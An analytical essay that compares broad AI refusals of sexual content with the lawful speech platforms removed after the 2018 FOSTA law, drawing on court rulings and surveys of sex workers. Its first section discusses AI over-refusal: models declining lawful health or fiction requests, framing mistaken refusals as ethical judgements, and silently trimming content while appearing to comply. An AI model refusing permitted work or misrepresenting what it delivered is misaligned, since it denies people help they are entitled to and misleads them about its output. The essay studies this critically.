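# Collateral harms of broad AI refusals of sexual content: evidence from platform liability laws

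## Platform liability, AI refusals and lawful sexual content

Developers of AI chatbots and image generators restrict sexual content, in large part to prevent abuse such as sexual material involving children and sexual images of real people made without their consent. These restrictions can also block lawful material, from health information to fiction. A similar trade-off arose with websites in the United States after April 2018, when the country enacted FOSTA (also called FOSTA-SESTA). The law made online platforms liable for promoting or facilitating prostitution and for sex trafficking, and platforms responded by removing lawful content as well. Researchers have since studied how this affected the people who used those sites. Their findings may help show what harm broad AI refusals do, if the two situations are similar enough.

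An AI service might receive the following four requests. A patient asks why sex has been painful since an operation. A woman who survived an assault asks for help putting the events in her draft court statement in order. A novelist asks for a love scene between two adult characters. A man asks for a sexual image of a colleague who has not agreed to it.

All four requests can contain the same words for sexual acts and body parts, so a rule based on those words would block or allow them all. The rule may even rank them backwards, since the survivor's statement is probably the most explicit and the request for the image may need hardly any sexual vocabulary. The man's request is abusive because it concerns a real person who has not consented, and a list of words cannot detect either fact.

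The novelist's scene is consensual adult material, meaning sexual content that involves only adults, real or fictional, and depicts no real person without that person's consent. The picture of the colleague would be non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning a sexual image of an identifiable person, real or AI-made, that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which also includes AI-made material, is a separate category. The patient is asking about sex and the survivor about a crime, so neither is requesting sexual material in the ordinary sense.

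### Where an AI service can refuse

A refusal can originate at four points: the developer's written policy, the model's training, a separate filter, or action against the user's account.

Written policies already treat the four requests differently. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, the patient gets an answer. One worked example is a blunt question about what happens during intercourse, and OpenAI marks a refusal to "generate erotic content" in reply as a violation. The survivor is mostly covered too, because the model may edit, translate or summarise sensitive text that the user supplies, since the user already has it. That exception excludes sexual content involving minors, so someone writing about childhood abuse depends on a narrower allowance for non-graphic accounts of personal harm. The novelist gets partial help. When a user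 asks for a steamy story about two people on a train, the model should write it without the explicit detail. OpenAI allows sensitive content in artistic contexts, but the example leaves it unclear where those begin. The company strictly prohibits sexual deepfakes, which is what the man wants.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits a broader range of content. It has separate bans on CSAM and on non-consensual intimate imagery, and a general ban on sexually explicit content, which covers depictions of sex acts, material about fetishes or fantasies, and erotic chat. The list contains no exception for fiction, so a novelist who asks for help with an explicit scene would breach the policy, as would a man who asks for a sexual image of his colleague, though under a different heading.

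The next step, training the model to follow the policy, is inexact. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its production models do not yet fully match the Model Spec. Training can lag behind changes to the rules or accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with them. It can never cover every situation, and a model may generalise from it in ways nobody intended. A model that has learned to decline erotica might therefore also decline the patient's question, even though no one wrote a rule against it.

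Many services also run a classifier, a separate model that assigns content to categories such as "sexual" or "sexual, involving a minor", usually with a score. The service can apply it to the user's message before the chatbot replies, or to the reply before the user sees it, and block whatever scores above a threshold. Anthropic tells users that hitting one of its real-time blocks "does not by itself indicate a violation", in effect acknowledging that the filters stop some permitted requests.

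Finally, the company can act against the user. Anthropic reserves the right to warn users and to throttle, suspend or terminate their access, and it reports CSAM to the authorities. Deplatforming, which means closing or restricting an account, is a heavier penalty than a refusal because the user loses everything else the service does. Developers intervene at more than one of these points. OpenAI, for instance, builds in protections against CSAM before it deploys a model and adds others in its live products.

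Some evidence suggests that models themselves refuse far more often than separate safety filters do. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models with 200 harmful prompts each. The models declined in 77% of cases and complied, wholly or partly, in 21%. A separate safety filter accounted for the remaining 2%. The split may differ for lawful requests or in consumer apps, since the study used only harmful prompts and a developer interface. About 70% of the models' refusals rested on ethical grounds, and only 6% cited the developer's rules. If models word their mistaken refusals the same way, a patient whose lawful question is refused will read that it was improper, when in fact the system misjudged it.

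### False refusals and missed abuse

A false refusal occurs when an AI system refuses a lawful request that its developer's policy allows or should allow. Over-refusal is a pattern of false refusals, whether it comes from a rule, a filter or training. Missed abuse is the opposite error, in which the system fulfils an abusive request or a filter lets abusive content through.

The words "or should allow" involve a judgement. Refusing the patient is a mistake by OpenAI's own standard, and anyone can test for it. But Anthropic's policy requires the model to refuse the novelist, so calling that a false refusal means arguing that the policy is too broad, which cannot be settled by measuring the model's accuracy.

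Some refusals are also hard to count. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes models that appear to comply but summarise, substitute or cut the material at issue. The survivor might get back a well-organised statement that reduces the assault to a phrase, and anyone counting only outright refusals would record that as help.

Lowering the score at which a given classifier blocks requests makes it miss less abuse but refuse more lawful requests, and raising the score does the reverse. Reducing both errors at once requires a system that better distinguishes abusive requests from lawful ones, which usually means giving it more information than the text of a single message.

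### What Section 230 protects and what FOSTA changed

Websites have long had to make a similar choice about what their users post. In the United States, Section 230, a 1996 statute, shields websites from most liability for those posts. A person libeled on a forum, for example, can sue the author but generally not the forum. The statute also protects sites that remove material in good faith, even when the Constitution protects that material. A site can therefore moderate as much or as little as it likes without becoming liable for what remains.

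Section 230 never shielded platforms from federal criminal law, and prosecutors used this exception before FOSTA existed. According to *Sex Trafficking* (2021), an audit that the Government Accountability Office prepared for Congress, the Justice Department brought a case against the owner of myredbook.com in June 2014 and won the first federal conviction of a platform operator for facilitating prostitution. Section 230 did mostly block prosecutions under state law and civil suits from people who said a website had profited from their exploitation.

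FOSTA narrowed that protection. It exposed platforms to state prosecutions and civil suits connected with sex trafficking, and it made it a federal crime to run a platform with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. It did not change the protection for removing content. From April 2018, platforms therefore faced a new legal risk if they kept a doubtful post, but almost none if they deleted a lawful one. This gave them a reason for over-removal, which is the removal of lawful content, or of the people who post it, to avoid liability for unlawful content.

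### Prostitution and sex trafficking

FOSTA applies to both prostitution and sex trafficking, which federal law otherwise treats separately. GAO defines prostitution as a reciprocal process in which people offer or seek sex acts in exchange for something of value. Sex trafficking is a form of exploitation that involves causing an adult to engage in commercial sex through force, fraud or coercion, or causing a child to do so by any means. Force is not required when the person is under 18 because, according to the Department of Justice's *Child Sex Trafficking in the United States* (2023), a minor cannot legally consent to a commercial sex act. Despite the name, trafficking need not involve moving anyone across a border.

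Prostitution between consenting adults is a crime in 49 of the 50 states, and Nevada permits it only at licensed establishments in ten counties. The term "sex work" also includes legal occupations such as stripping and performing in pornography. Much of what sex workers write online is lawful even where prostitution is not, such as health advice, warnings about violent clients, and arguments for changing the law. GAO notes that people disagree about whether prostitution is itself a form of sexual exploitation. Those who believe it is have less reason to object to a law that groups it with trafficking, though even they might want the health advice to stay online.

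Advertisements for trafficking and for consensual sex work look alike. Justice Department officials told GAO that advertisements rarely, if ever, indicate that trafficking is taking place. An advertisement may offer "time and company", or a massage, whether the person in it works by choice or under threat, although some use coded language to hint that the person is young. A website that must remove trafficking but cannot identify it from the text can either look for more evidence about each advertiser or drop the whole category. Critics thought FOSTA took the second approach by design. In 2018 remarks that The New Republic later published, Laura LeMoon, an advocate for sex workers' rights and against trafficking, described the assumption that "if we go after all prostitution", some trafficking will be in there anyway.

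AI developers also sometimes group human trafficking and prostitution together. In its list of illegal activities, Anthropic forbids users to "engage in or facilitate human trafficking or prostitution". Both are illegal in most of the United States, so a ban on facilitating them is unremarkable. But a model or classifier that applies the ban by treating them as one subject could refuse to help a sex worker who asks how to screen a client for violence.

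### The analogy and its status

The argument connecting FOSTA to AI is that a company may face prosecution, lawsuits or public anger if it lets abuse through, while the loss from blocking lawful content falls mainly on people such as patients, novelists and sex workers. A company that cannot easily tell the two apart will therefore block both.

When missed abuse costs a company far more than a false refusal, the company can do better by refusing requests that are almost all lawful. Let *p* be the probability that a request is abusive, *M* the cost to the company of missed abuse, and *F* the cost to the company of a false refusal. Answering has an expected cost of *pM* and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, so the company does better to refuse whenever *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If, for illustration, *M* is a thousand times *F*, the threshold is about 0.1%. If one in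 every 500 requests of some ambiguous kind is abusive, and the company cannot tell which, it then refuses all 500, including 499 lawful ones.

That result can be justified. For abuse as grave as CSAM, the public would also put *M* very high and accept many false refusals to prevent a single case. The complaint against FOSTA, and by extension against broad AI refusals, is that the company's estimate of *F* leaves out most of what the refused person loses. The result also depends on the company being unable to tell the requests apart. With a better classifier or more context, *p* would fall close to zero for the patient and rise sharply for the man with the photograph, and the company would answer the patient and refuse the man even with *M* and *F* unchanged.

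For AI, all of this is a hypothesis. Chatbot developers differ from classified-advertising sites in their legal position and in what they lose by turning customers away, and the direct evidence so far is limited and mixed. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* reports one case that fits the hypothesis, in which a model declined to list people accused of sexual harassment or assault, although Wikipedia publishes such a list. The stated aim was to minimise legal risk, but the stated reason for a refusal is weak evidence of the developer's motives.

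*Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026), a much larger study, points the other way. It ran 40,800 tests on six leading models, using 400 books. Half of the books had drawn challenges documented by the American Library Association, 40% of those over sexual content, *Lolita* among them. The models declined to discuss the challenged books in only 0.07% of cases, but they added cautionary language 8 to 15 percentage points more often for those books. Among the features of the books themselves, sexual content was the strongest trigger for warnings. Discussing a published novel is an easier request than writing a new explicit scene, so the finding does not help the novelist much. But it is evidence against the claim that leading models refuse whenever sex comes up.

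## How FOSTA led platforms to remove lawful speech

FOSTA created a new crime and narrowed Section 230's protection from liability, but it did not order any website to delete anything. Platforms had to decide for themselves what was safe to keep.

### The new offence and the exceptions to Section 230

Section 2421A of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Promotion or facilitation of prostitution and reckless disregard of sex trafficking* (2021), makes it a crime to own, manage or operate an "interactive computer service" with the intent to promote or facilitate the prostitution of another person. These services include websites, chat rooms and search engines. The maximum sentence is ten years, and an attempt or conspiracy carries the same penalty.

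An aggravated form of the offense carries up to 25 years in prison. The prosecutor must prove the same intent and also show that the operator promoted or facilitated the prostitution of five or more people, or acted in reckless disregard of the fact that this conduct contributed to sex trafficking. A website can easily reach the five-person threshold, so an operator who had the forbidden intent would probably face the longer sentence.

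Anyone injured by an aggravated violation can sue for damages and legal fees, and the court must order restitution if the violation involved reckless disregard of trafficking. Operators have one special defence if they can prove that promoting prostitution is legal in the place they were targeting. It does not apply to the charge of reckless disregard, and it would rarely help a national website because prostitution is legal only in parts of Nevada.

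Besides creating a new crime, FOSTA added exceptions to Section 230. As Judge Millett (2023) explained in *Woodhull Freedom Foundation v. United States of America*, a decision of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, trafficking victims may now sue a platform under an older civil statute if the conduct underlying the claim violates section 1591, the federal sex-trafficking law. States may prosecute a platform if its conduct would violate section 1591 or the new section 2421A. Congress also applied these exceptions to conduct from before FOSTA, so platforms could be liable for old posts. The new federal crime covers only conduct from 11 April 2018 onwards, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. The exceptions do not mention the new civil claim under section 2421A, so a platform facing such a suit could still argue that Section 230 protects it.

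### What "promote or facilitate" could mean

Section 2421A does not define "promote", "facilitate" or "prostitution". Prostitution is not itself a federal crime, so an operator has to look mainly to state law for its meaning. Street prostitution and brothels are clear enough cases, but sites for "sugar dating", where people offer company to someone who supports them financially, are less clear. GAO counted these sites as part of the online commercial sex market. Although GAO was describing the market and not ruling on the law, its classification would not reassure the sites' operators.

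"Facilitate" caused more trouble because in ordinary English it means to make something easier. A page that warns sex workers about a violent client makes their work easier, and so does a list of payment companies that will accept them as customers. In criminal law the word often has a narrower meaning, close to "aid and abet", which requires intending to help someone commit the crime. In April 2018, website operators could not know which meaning a court would choose.

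Alex Andrews, an advocate for sex workers, runs a website of this kind called Rate That Rescue, where sex workers can report violence by clients and share information about services, including payment processors. Andrews and four other plaintiffs challenged FOSTA in June 2018, before anyone had prosecuted them. The trial court dismissed the case for lack of standing to sue. In *Woodhull Freedom Foundation v. United States* (2020), the D.C. Circuit reversed, finding that at least two of the plaintiffs had standing. It reasoned that both readings of "facilitate" were possible, and that the information about payment processors arguably brought Andrews's site within the law under either one.

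In principle, the intent requirement protects people like Andrews, because they publish warnings about violent clients to prevent violence. But a prosecutor can still dispute their intent at trial, and even a site owner who expects to win may want to avoid a trial.

### Why a cautious platform removes whole categories

Suppose that a platform earns a benefit *b* from keeping an item, that the item has a probability *p* of creating liability, and that the resulting loss would be *L*. A platform that cares only about its expected profit keeps the item if

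*b* > *pL*,

which means that it removes anything with a *p* above *b*/*L*. This is nearly the same rule as the refusal threshold for AI systems, with the platform's small gain from a post in the place of the cost of a false refusal.

In a hypothetical example, if an advertisement earns the platform five cents and a case over it would cost $100,000, then *b*/*L* is 0.05/100,000, or one in two million. The platform removes any such advertisement with a higher chance of leading to a case, because a single case would cost as much as two million of these advertisements earn.

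Having someone review each advertisement can cost a platform more than the advertisement earns. If an advertisement earns five cents, and a reviewer paid $18 an hour takes 30 seconds to read it, the review costs 15 cents. The platform would then save money by deleting the advertisement unread, even if the reviewer never made a mistake. If one in every 100,000 approved advertisements also led to $100,000 in liability, each approval would have an additional expected cost of $1. More careful review would not necessarily reduce that cost much, because advertisements for trafficking rarely look different from the rest.

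Reviewing posts can also create legal risk, because liability under parts of FOSTA depends on what the platform knew. A company whose staff have read a post will find it harder to claim it didn't know what the post said.

This is why platforms tend to remove whole categories first. A platform usually has some idea of the average risk in a section of its site but cannot tell which items account for it. Checking every item costs money, while closing the section takes a single decision. A million of these five-cent advertisements a year bring in $50,000, so the platform loses money on the section if it expects more than one $100,000 case every two years. Closing the section may also make intent harder to prove, since a prosecutor could cite a heading like "escorts" as evidence of it.

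The rule also implies that companies for which sexual content is a sideline will drop it first, because they have the least reason to keep it. If a specialist site charges $5 for an advertisement, its threshold is one in 20,000, a hundred times higher than the general site's. The companies with the least reason to keep sexual content are often the ones that ordinary people use.

A weakness of this model is that section 2421A attaches liability to an operator who runs a service with a certain intent, not to an individual item. So *p* is the chance that an advertisement helps to bring a case against the company, not the chance that it offers prostitution. The chance that it offers prostitution would be high for some categories, but *p* may be tiny for an honest general-purpose site. However, $100,000 is a modest figure for *L*, because a company can spend that much defending a case it wins,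 and no sum of money is really equivalent to a long prison sentence for the owner. The formula explains how a very small risk can justify a removal, but whether it did so in practice depends on what platforms removed and why.

### What platforms removed in 2018

The clearest case is Craigslist, the classified-advertising site. Congress passed FOSTA on 21 March 2018. On 23 March, before the president had signed it, Craigslist closed its entire personals section and named FOSTA as the reason. Millett noted that the closure included the non-sexual categories, so people looking for a friend or a tennis partner lost the section along with people selling sex.

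Craigslist also removed its "therapeutic services" section, and with it the advertisements of Eric Koszyk, a licensed massage therapist. Koszyk, a plaintiff in *Woodhull*, reported losing clients and revenue. In 2020 the D.C. Circuit found that the removal was traceable to FOSTA, and thought that striking down the law would probably bring the advertisements back. That finding concerned Koszyk's right to sue, which takes less proof than winning the case, but together with Craigslist's own explanation it leaves little doubt that FOSTA caused the removal.

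Other sites gave similar reasons. An operator quoted in a brief for the 2023 case said FOSTA made sites run by small organisations "much riskier to operate", and complained that the words "or facilitate" were "ill-defined". This fits the formula, since a small organisation has little income to cover even one lawsuit.

FOSTA led some organisations to hold back speech before it reached a platform. The Woodhull Freedom Foundation, which works for the health and safety of sex workers, censored its own publications in case a prosecutor regarded them as promoting sex work. Another organisation, on whose board Andrews sits, abandoned an electronic tool that would have let sex workers report violence. Both accounts come from plaintiffs suing to overturn the law, who had a reason to stress its effects. But the accounts are specific about what was withheld and why, and nobody else is likely to have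 recorded a tool that was never released. Two other plaintiffs, Human Rights Watch and the Internet Archive, described their fear of prosecution and the danger to their work, which is weaker evidence than an actual removal.

FOSTA's role is less certain in two other well-known cases. On 21 March 2018, the day Congress passed the bill, Reddit banned several communities where people discussed or arranged paid sex. It did so under a new rule that also banned certain transactions involving guns, drugs, alcohol and tobacco. FOSTA may have prompted the part of the rule on paid sexual services, but it cannot explain the rest. In the same month, pornography performers reported that Google Drive was locking or deleting their files. Google already restricted sexually explicit material, and the evidence linking FOSTA to these reports is mostly their timing.

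Federal authorities seized Backpage, then the biggest site for buying and selling sex, on 6 April 2018, five days before FOSTA became law, and charged the people behind it under older laws. FOSTA therefore did not cause the largest closure of the period. Studies that compare the months before and after April 2018 measure the combined effects of the seizure and the law. Advertisers who lost Backpage were not victims of over-removal under FOSTA.

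### How often prosecutors used the law

Prosecutors rarely used the new offence, section 2421A. They brought at least two cases in its first three years, and neither had produced a conviction under that section by then. GAO's often-cited count of one case by March 2021 covers only the aggravated form of the offence. In that case, prosecutors charged Wilhan Martono, the owner of cityxguide.com, in June 2020 with both kinds of aggravated violation. An earlier prosecution, *USA v. Palms*, in Oklahoma in June 2019, included the basic offence, but the judge acquitted the defendant on that count without sending it to the jury.

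Civil suits under the new section were just as rare. GAO found one, from November 2020, in which a person who claimed to be a trafficking victim sought $26 million. The court dismissed it four months later.

Justice Department officials told GAO that there had been few prosecutions under FOSTA because the law was new and did not cover conduct before April 2018, and because prosecutors were already succeeding with racketeering and money laundering charges. From 2014 through 2020, the department brought at least 11 cases against people who controlled platforms in the commercial sex market, most of them without FOSTA. The officials saw a future use for the law's aggravated offence. It carries up to 25 years in prison, while the older charges typically carry maximums of 5, 10 or 20, and adding it gives a jury another way to convict.

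Platforms may have overreacted to some extent, since two cases in three years is a very low rate for an industry with thousands of websites. But the number of prosecutions also depends on how platforms behaved. Craigslist removed its personals before anyone could charge it, and other operators moved abroad, so FOSTA may have prevented some cases by deterring platforms. Companies also could not have known in March 2018 how rarely the law would be enforced. The figures do show that a law can cause a good deal of over-removal with almost no enforcement. The platforms that closed sections in the first week were responding to the law's text and their lawyers' advice.

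### How the courts narrowed FOSTA

Appeals courts took more than four years to establish that FOSTA's text was narrower in meaning than many platforms had feared.

The first major ruling came in 2022 from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. In *Jane Does, No. 1-6 v. Reddit, Inc* (reproduced by FindLaw), users had posted sexual images of minors on Reddit. One of those minors, by then an adult, and the parents of the others sued. They had reported the images hundreds of times. Reddit sometimes took them down, but users soon posted them again. The plaintiffs argued that Reddit had profited from the traffic, and that FOSTA let them sue because users had broken the trafficking law.

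The court disagreed, holding that FOSTA's exception applies only if the website's own conduct violates section 1591, which means the company must have known about the trafficking and actively assisted it. Ignoring where the money comes from is not enough. Trial courts in California had previously disagreed about whether it was enough that a platform should have known about the trafficking.

The judges found support in the bill's drafting history. The first House version would have exposed websites to every civil claim under the trafficking statute. Industry representatives warned of "a deluge of frivolous litigation", and the Senate added the knowledge requirement. Ann Wagner, the bill's original sponsor in the House, complained that the change would leave victims without a practical remedy. The court agreed with Wagner about the result but said it could not rewrite the statute.

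So the threat of civil suits was much weaker than it had seemed to platforms in early 2018. The result is hard to defend on grounds of either free speech or victim protection. Koszyk lost massage advertisements that nobody had accused of being illegal, while families whose children's images were on Reddit could not sue the site under the law Congress had passed for trafficking victims.

In *Woodhull*, decided in July 2023, the D.C. Circuit upheld FOSTA in full by reading "promote or facilitate" in its criminal offence as aiding and abetting. Millett gave several grounds for this reading. "Promoting prostitution" has a settled meaning in criminal law, covering acts such as recruiting a prostitute or finding customers for one. Two weeks earlier, in *United States v. Hansen*, the Supreme Court had treated "facilitation" as another name for aiding and abetting. The offence also concerns the prostitution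 "of another person", which points to a particular person whose prostitution the operator means to assist, not to prostitution as a subject.

Under Judge Millett's narrow reading of "facilitate", FOSTA's offence does not cover general advocacy about prostitution, general advice to sex workers on protecting themselves from abuse, or the preservation of old web pages as a historical record. This resolves most of the concerns of the Woodhull foundation, Human Rights Watch and the Internet Archive. Millett acknowledged that the word could have a broader meaning, but chose the narrower one partly because the broader one would raise serious constitutional problems.

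The EFF, a digital-rights group whose lawyers represented the challengers, welcomed the narrowing but warned that it left online intermediaries uncertain. For example, in 2020 the court thought that sharing information about payment processors might be unlawful even under the narrow reading, and the 2023 list of protected purposes does not include such sharing. The decision also binds only the federal courts in its own circuit, so a state prosecutor elsewhere could still argue for a broader reading.

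The two rulings lowered *p* in the formula for most lawful posts, in some cases by a lot, but they did not raise *b*. A company that has closed a section, lost its users and avoided the subject for five years has little to gain by reopening it, even if its lawyers now think the risk is small.

### Laws that act on notice of a specific item

Copyright law handles unlawful posts differently. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA), a copyright holder sends the website a notice identifying the infringing item, and the site must remove it promptly to keep its protection from liability. The poster can send a counter-notice and may have the item restored. A music-sharing forum therefore has a reason to delete songs that record companies complain about, but much less reason to stop people from posting music.

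This arrangement also produces errors, mostly from false notices. Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026) describes a notice that temporarily took down an article about a search-marketing firm. Senders of bad notices also face little risk. *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case* (Gedlu, 2026) reports that a federal court in Massachusetts ruled in September 2026 that copyright holders may send a notice if they sincerely believe their work was infringed, even if that belief is unreasonable. Gedlu writes for the EFF, which represents the losing side, a local news group called Channel 781 News, and plans to appeal. These cases show how false notices work, but not how common they are.

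The U.S. Congress used a stricter version of the same method for non-consensual intimate imagery. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) requires platforms that host users' content to remove such images, whether they are real photographs or AI-made. According to the FTC (2026), a platform must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request, along with any identical copies it knows of, and each violation can cost up to $53,088. President Trump signed the Act on 19 May 2025, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, began enforcing the removal rules exactly a year later.

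According to the National Law Review, a valid request needs a signature, enough information to find the image, a short statement that the requester believes in good faith that the depiction was not consensual, and contact details. The statement about consent matters most because nobody can tell from a photograph whether the person in it agreed to its publication, and the request at least provides a claim about that. FOSTA gave platforms no comparable information about their advertisements.

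Once a request arrives, though, the platform has a strong incentive to grant it. With a penalty of $53,088 and a benefit of five cents from keeping the image up, removal is the better choice whenever the chance that the request is valid exceeds about one in a million. The company will therefore remove the image unless it is almost certain that the request is invalid. The act also protects platforms that remove material in good faith, even if the material turns out to be lawful. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that, unlike copyright law, the act sets a fixed 48-hour deadline and gives the person who posted the image no counter-notice or procedure for getting it restored.

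Critics expect the Take It Down Act to remove a lot of lawful speech. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that non-consensual intimate imagery is a serious harm but calls the act "a weapon of mass censorship". The Regulatory Review's *The Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) adds that people who send fraudulent requests face no liability under the act. It also suggests that Congress may have deliberately left out a counter-notice process to spare victims a second ordeal. That seems a good reason, since victims should not have to argue with the person who posted the image to get it taken down.

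These are predictions, since Miers wrote almost a year before enforcement began and The Regulatory Review published its article only eight days after. The act does limit the damage in one respect, because a platform's duty to remove an image begins with a request about that particular image. Someone who wants to suppress lawful pictures has to report them one by one, and an adult performer's work should stay online if nobody reports it. A small site might still decide that it doesn't have the staff to handle requests within 48 hours, and ban nudity altogether. If many sites did so, the act would start to cause the same category-wide removals as FOSTA.

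Early enforcement has concentrated on easier targets, such as companies with no removal process at all. In May 2026 the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. It told them they appeared to be breaking the law because they gave victims no way to request removal. Mufarrige, who heads the agency's consumer-protection bureau, gave them 48 hours to make contact about a plan to comply. In September the agency was still asking the public to report platforms that had missed the removal deadline (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). An ordinary platform can learn little from the letters about what would happen if it took a third day to check a doubtful request, so until the FTC makes that clear, the cautious choice is to delete the image.

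## What sex workers and other users lost

In the earlier calculation, a platform lost five cents by deleting an advertisement. The person who had placed it might lose a week's income, but the platform had no reason to consider that. Most figures on such losses come from two surveys of sex workers.

### The two surveys

*Erased*, a 2020 report by Blunt and Wolf, covers 98 people who completed an online survey and 38 mainly street-based workers who answered a spoken version. Hacking//Hustling, a collective of sex workers and allies, published it. The online survey went out through Twitter and a New York coalition that works with sex workers, about 18 months after FOSTA became law. The street-based group came from Whose Corner Is It Anyway, a mutual-aid organisation in western Massachusetts for low-income workers who use drugs. Blunt and Wolf consider this smaller group's results largely inconclusive,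 and they give its size as 36, 38 and 41 in different places.

Majic, Ditmore and Li (2024) surveyed 440 people in the first half of 2023 for *440 Sex Workers Cannot Be Wrong*. All said they had done sex work in the United States and had used at least one online platform for it. Most (70%) had sold services by phone, text or webcam, and a quarter had worked on the street. The team also interviewed 40 of the respondents, according to Woodhull Freedom Foundation's *Silencing Sex Workers*, but the 2024 article draws only on the survey. Woodhull paid for the research and had a stake in the outcome as the lead plaintiff against FOSTA, but the article was peer-reviewed and reports several results that contradict what the researchers expected.

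### Advertising and income

Self-employed sex workers need new clients, and until 2018 many found them through free advertisements on Craigslist and Backpage. Many of the sites that remained charged a fee. Jones (2022), in *FOSTA*, found that in 2019 one of the largest escort sites charged $240 a month for a basic advertisement in New York and $445 for a prominent one. In Blunt and Wolf's online group, 40% had found more than half of their clients through Backpage, and 46% could not afford to place an advertisement.

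About 72% of the online group reported more economic instability after April 2018, compared with 19% of the street-based group. If a general downturn had caused the losses, it should also have hurt the street-based workers, who lived through the same months but depended far less on websites. The comparison is rough because the two groups differed in many other ways, and nobody in the street-based group felt financially secure, so they may have had less to lose. Blunt and Wolf asked about "before" and "after" April 2018, not about the law itself, because the seizure of Backpage fell in the same month as FOSTA.

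Of the 440 people who responded to Majic and colleagues' survey, 344 (78.2%) had lost access to at least one platform, most often social media, dating sites or payment services. The researchers reported that 88.4% of those 344 lost income as a result, but their detailed breakdown gives 84.4%, or 227 of the 269 people who answered the income question. They combined "dropped a lot" with "dropped a little", so the percentages don't show how much money people lost. Of the 228 who answered a follow-up question, 31.6% said their income had never recovered.

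This is partly because an account holds things its owner built up over years. Among 270 people who described the hardships that followed, 64% had lost clients, 53% subscribers or followers, and 40% videos or other content they had made. Fourteen percent said their housing had become unstable. Of 312 people who described their response, 45% opened a new account and 42% moved to another platform, where they would probably have had to find their followers again.

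### Screening and warnings about violent clients

Before agreeing to meet a new client, a sex worker may ask for his real name and for references from other workers he has seen. She may then look him up on a "bad date list", a shared record that warns other workers about clients who have been violent or refused to pay. *The needs and preferences of Eastern Canadian sex workers* describes how advance contact also gives both sides time to agree on terms. On the street, a worker who fears arrest often has less than five minutes to settle the price, set limits and judge whether the man is safe.

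These practices are common well beyond the United States. *The Use of Information and Communication Technologies by Sex Workers* (Bernier, Shah and colleagues, 2021) covers 41 studies from 12 countries on how sex workers use phones and the internet to manage the risks of their work.

Workers lost these protections in several ways after April 2018. Some tools disappeared, including VerifyHim, a site for checking clients. Clients also became more reluctant to identify themselves. Mason, an escort interviewed by Jones, said new clients became "so much more cagey about screening" because they suspected he was a police officer. Workers also grew more careful about what they wrote. Another interviewee, Alex, stopped telling clients in advance what a meeting would involve, which protects him from the police but makes a misunderstanding more likely. Workers who have lost income may also accept clients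 they would once have turned away.

The interviews show how screening can break down, and the surveys give some idea of how often it did. In Blunt and Wolf's online group, 21% could no longer reach safety resources they had used before. Majic and colleagues asked a similar question of people who had heard of FOSTA, and 22.5% of the 302 who answered had lost screening tools, or about 68 people out of the full sample of 440. It is reassuring that the figures are nearly the same in two surveys more than three years apart, though most respondents in both did not report this loss.

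Street-based workers in Massachusetts kept their bad date lists because they shared them on paper and by word of mouth, which reaches fewer people than posting online but leaves no list for a website to delete.

About 12% of the same 302 people said they had started or returned to street work, which is much more dangerous than indoor work. In *The illegal market for sex in the United States*, Shah (2026) cites a survey in England in which 44% of outdoor workers reported violence from a client, compared with 18% of indoor workers.

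*Erased* is often cited for the claim that violence rose after FOSTA, but its figures do not establish this. In its table, 36% of online respondents had experienced violence before April 2018 and 33.8% had experienced it since. The text describes these percentages as the share of people who faced *increased* violence. The first period also covers a person's whole life before April 2018, while the second covers less than two years. A similar share in a much shorter time could mean that violence became more frequent, but it could also mean that people remember recent attacks better. A yearly rate cannot be calculated without knowing how long each person had been working. Among street-based respondents, the share in the table fell from 22.8% to 13.9%, although the text again describes an increase. City-level crime data provide a better test.

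FOSTA also changed how sex workers talked to each other. Of the 302 people who described their response to the law, 32.5% had stopped taking part in some online forums, where newcomers might have learned how to work safely. But 22.5% had started organising, writing or identifying themselves publicly as sex workers. *Sex workers, online platforms, and deplatforming* (Majic and Ditmore, 2026), which combined the survey with the interviews, found that people who lost accounts often became more politically active, despite the risk of prosecution. The survey cannot show whether the withdrawal or the activism was the larger effect.

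### Payment accounts and the money in them

Sex workers told Blunt and Wolf that payment companies had closed their accounts after a client typed a word like "nudes" in the payment note or falsely reported a charge as fraud, or after an abusive partner complained to the company. The account's owner then loses a way of being paid and sometimes the balance. The closure can also affect accounts the person uses outside work if they share the same credit card.

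A third of the sex workers in Blunt and Wolf's online group had lost a payment account. Few of the street-based workers could have lost one, since 78% had no bank account and only 10% had ever received an online payment for sex work.

Majic and colleagues asked people who had lost a payment account what happened to their money, and 52 answered. In 36 cases, the company had kept the balance. Fourteen of those people had recovered it, 15 had not, and seven were still trying, so 22 of the 52 (42%) were without their money at the time of the survey. Majic and colleagues suggest that payment companies may be holding "potentially enormous sums" from sex workers, but this is speculative because the article gives no amounts and the sample is so small. Still, the 22 cases are reason enough to ask why a company may keep the balance at all, especially when the work was lawful, as webcam performance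 is.

### Differences by race, gender and disability

Majic and colleagues expected platforms to remove people of colour, transgender people and disabled people more often than others, and expected those groups to lose more when removed. Contrary to the first expectation, they found no significant relationship between losing an account and race, gender or disability.

Again contrary to expectation, race and gender made no significant difference to whether people reported a fall in income, and disabled people were less likely to report one, at 68.5% compared with 87.7% of people who were not disabled. The authors suggest that disabled respondents had little income left to lose, since more than half of them earned under $35,000. This explanation is plausible but untested. If it is correct, the lower percentage does not imply that disabled people suffered less hardship.

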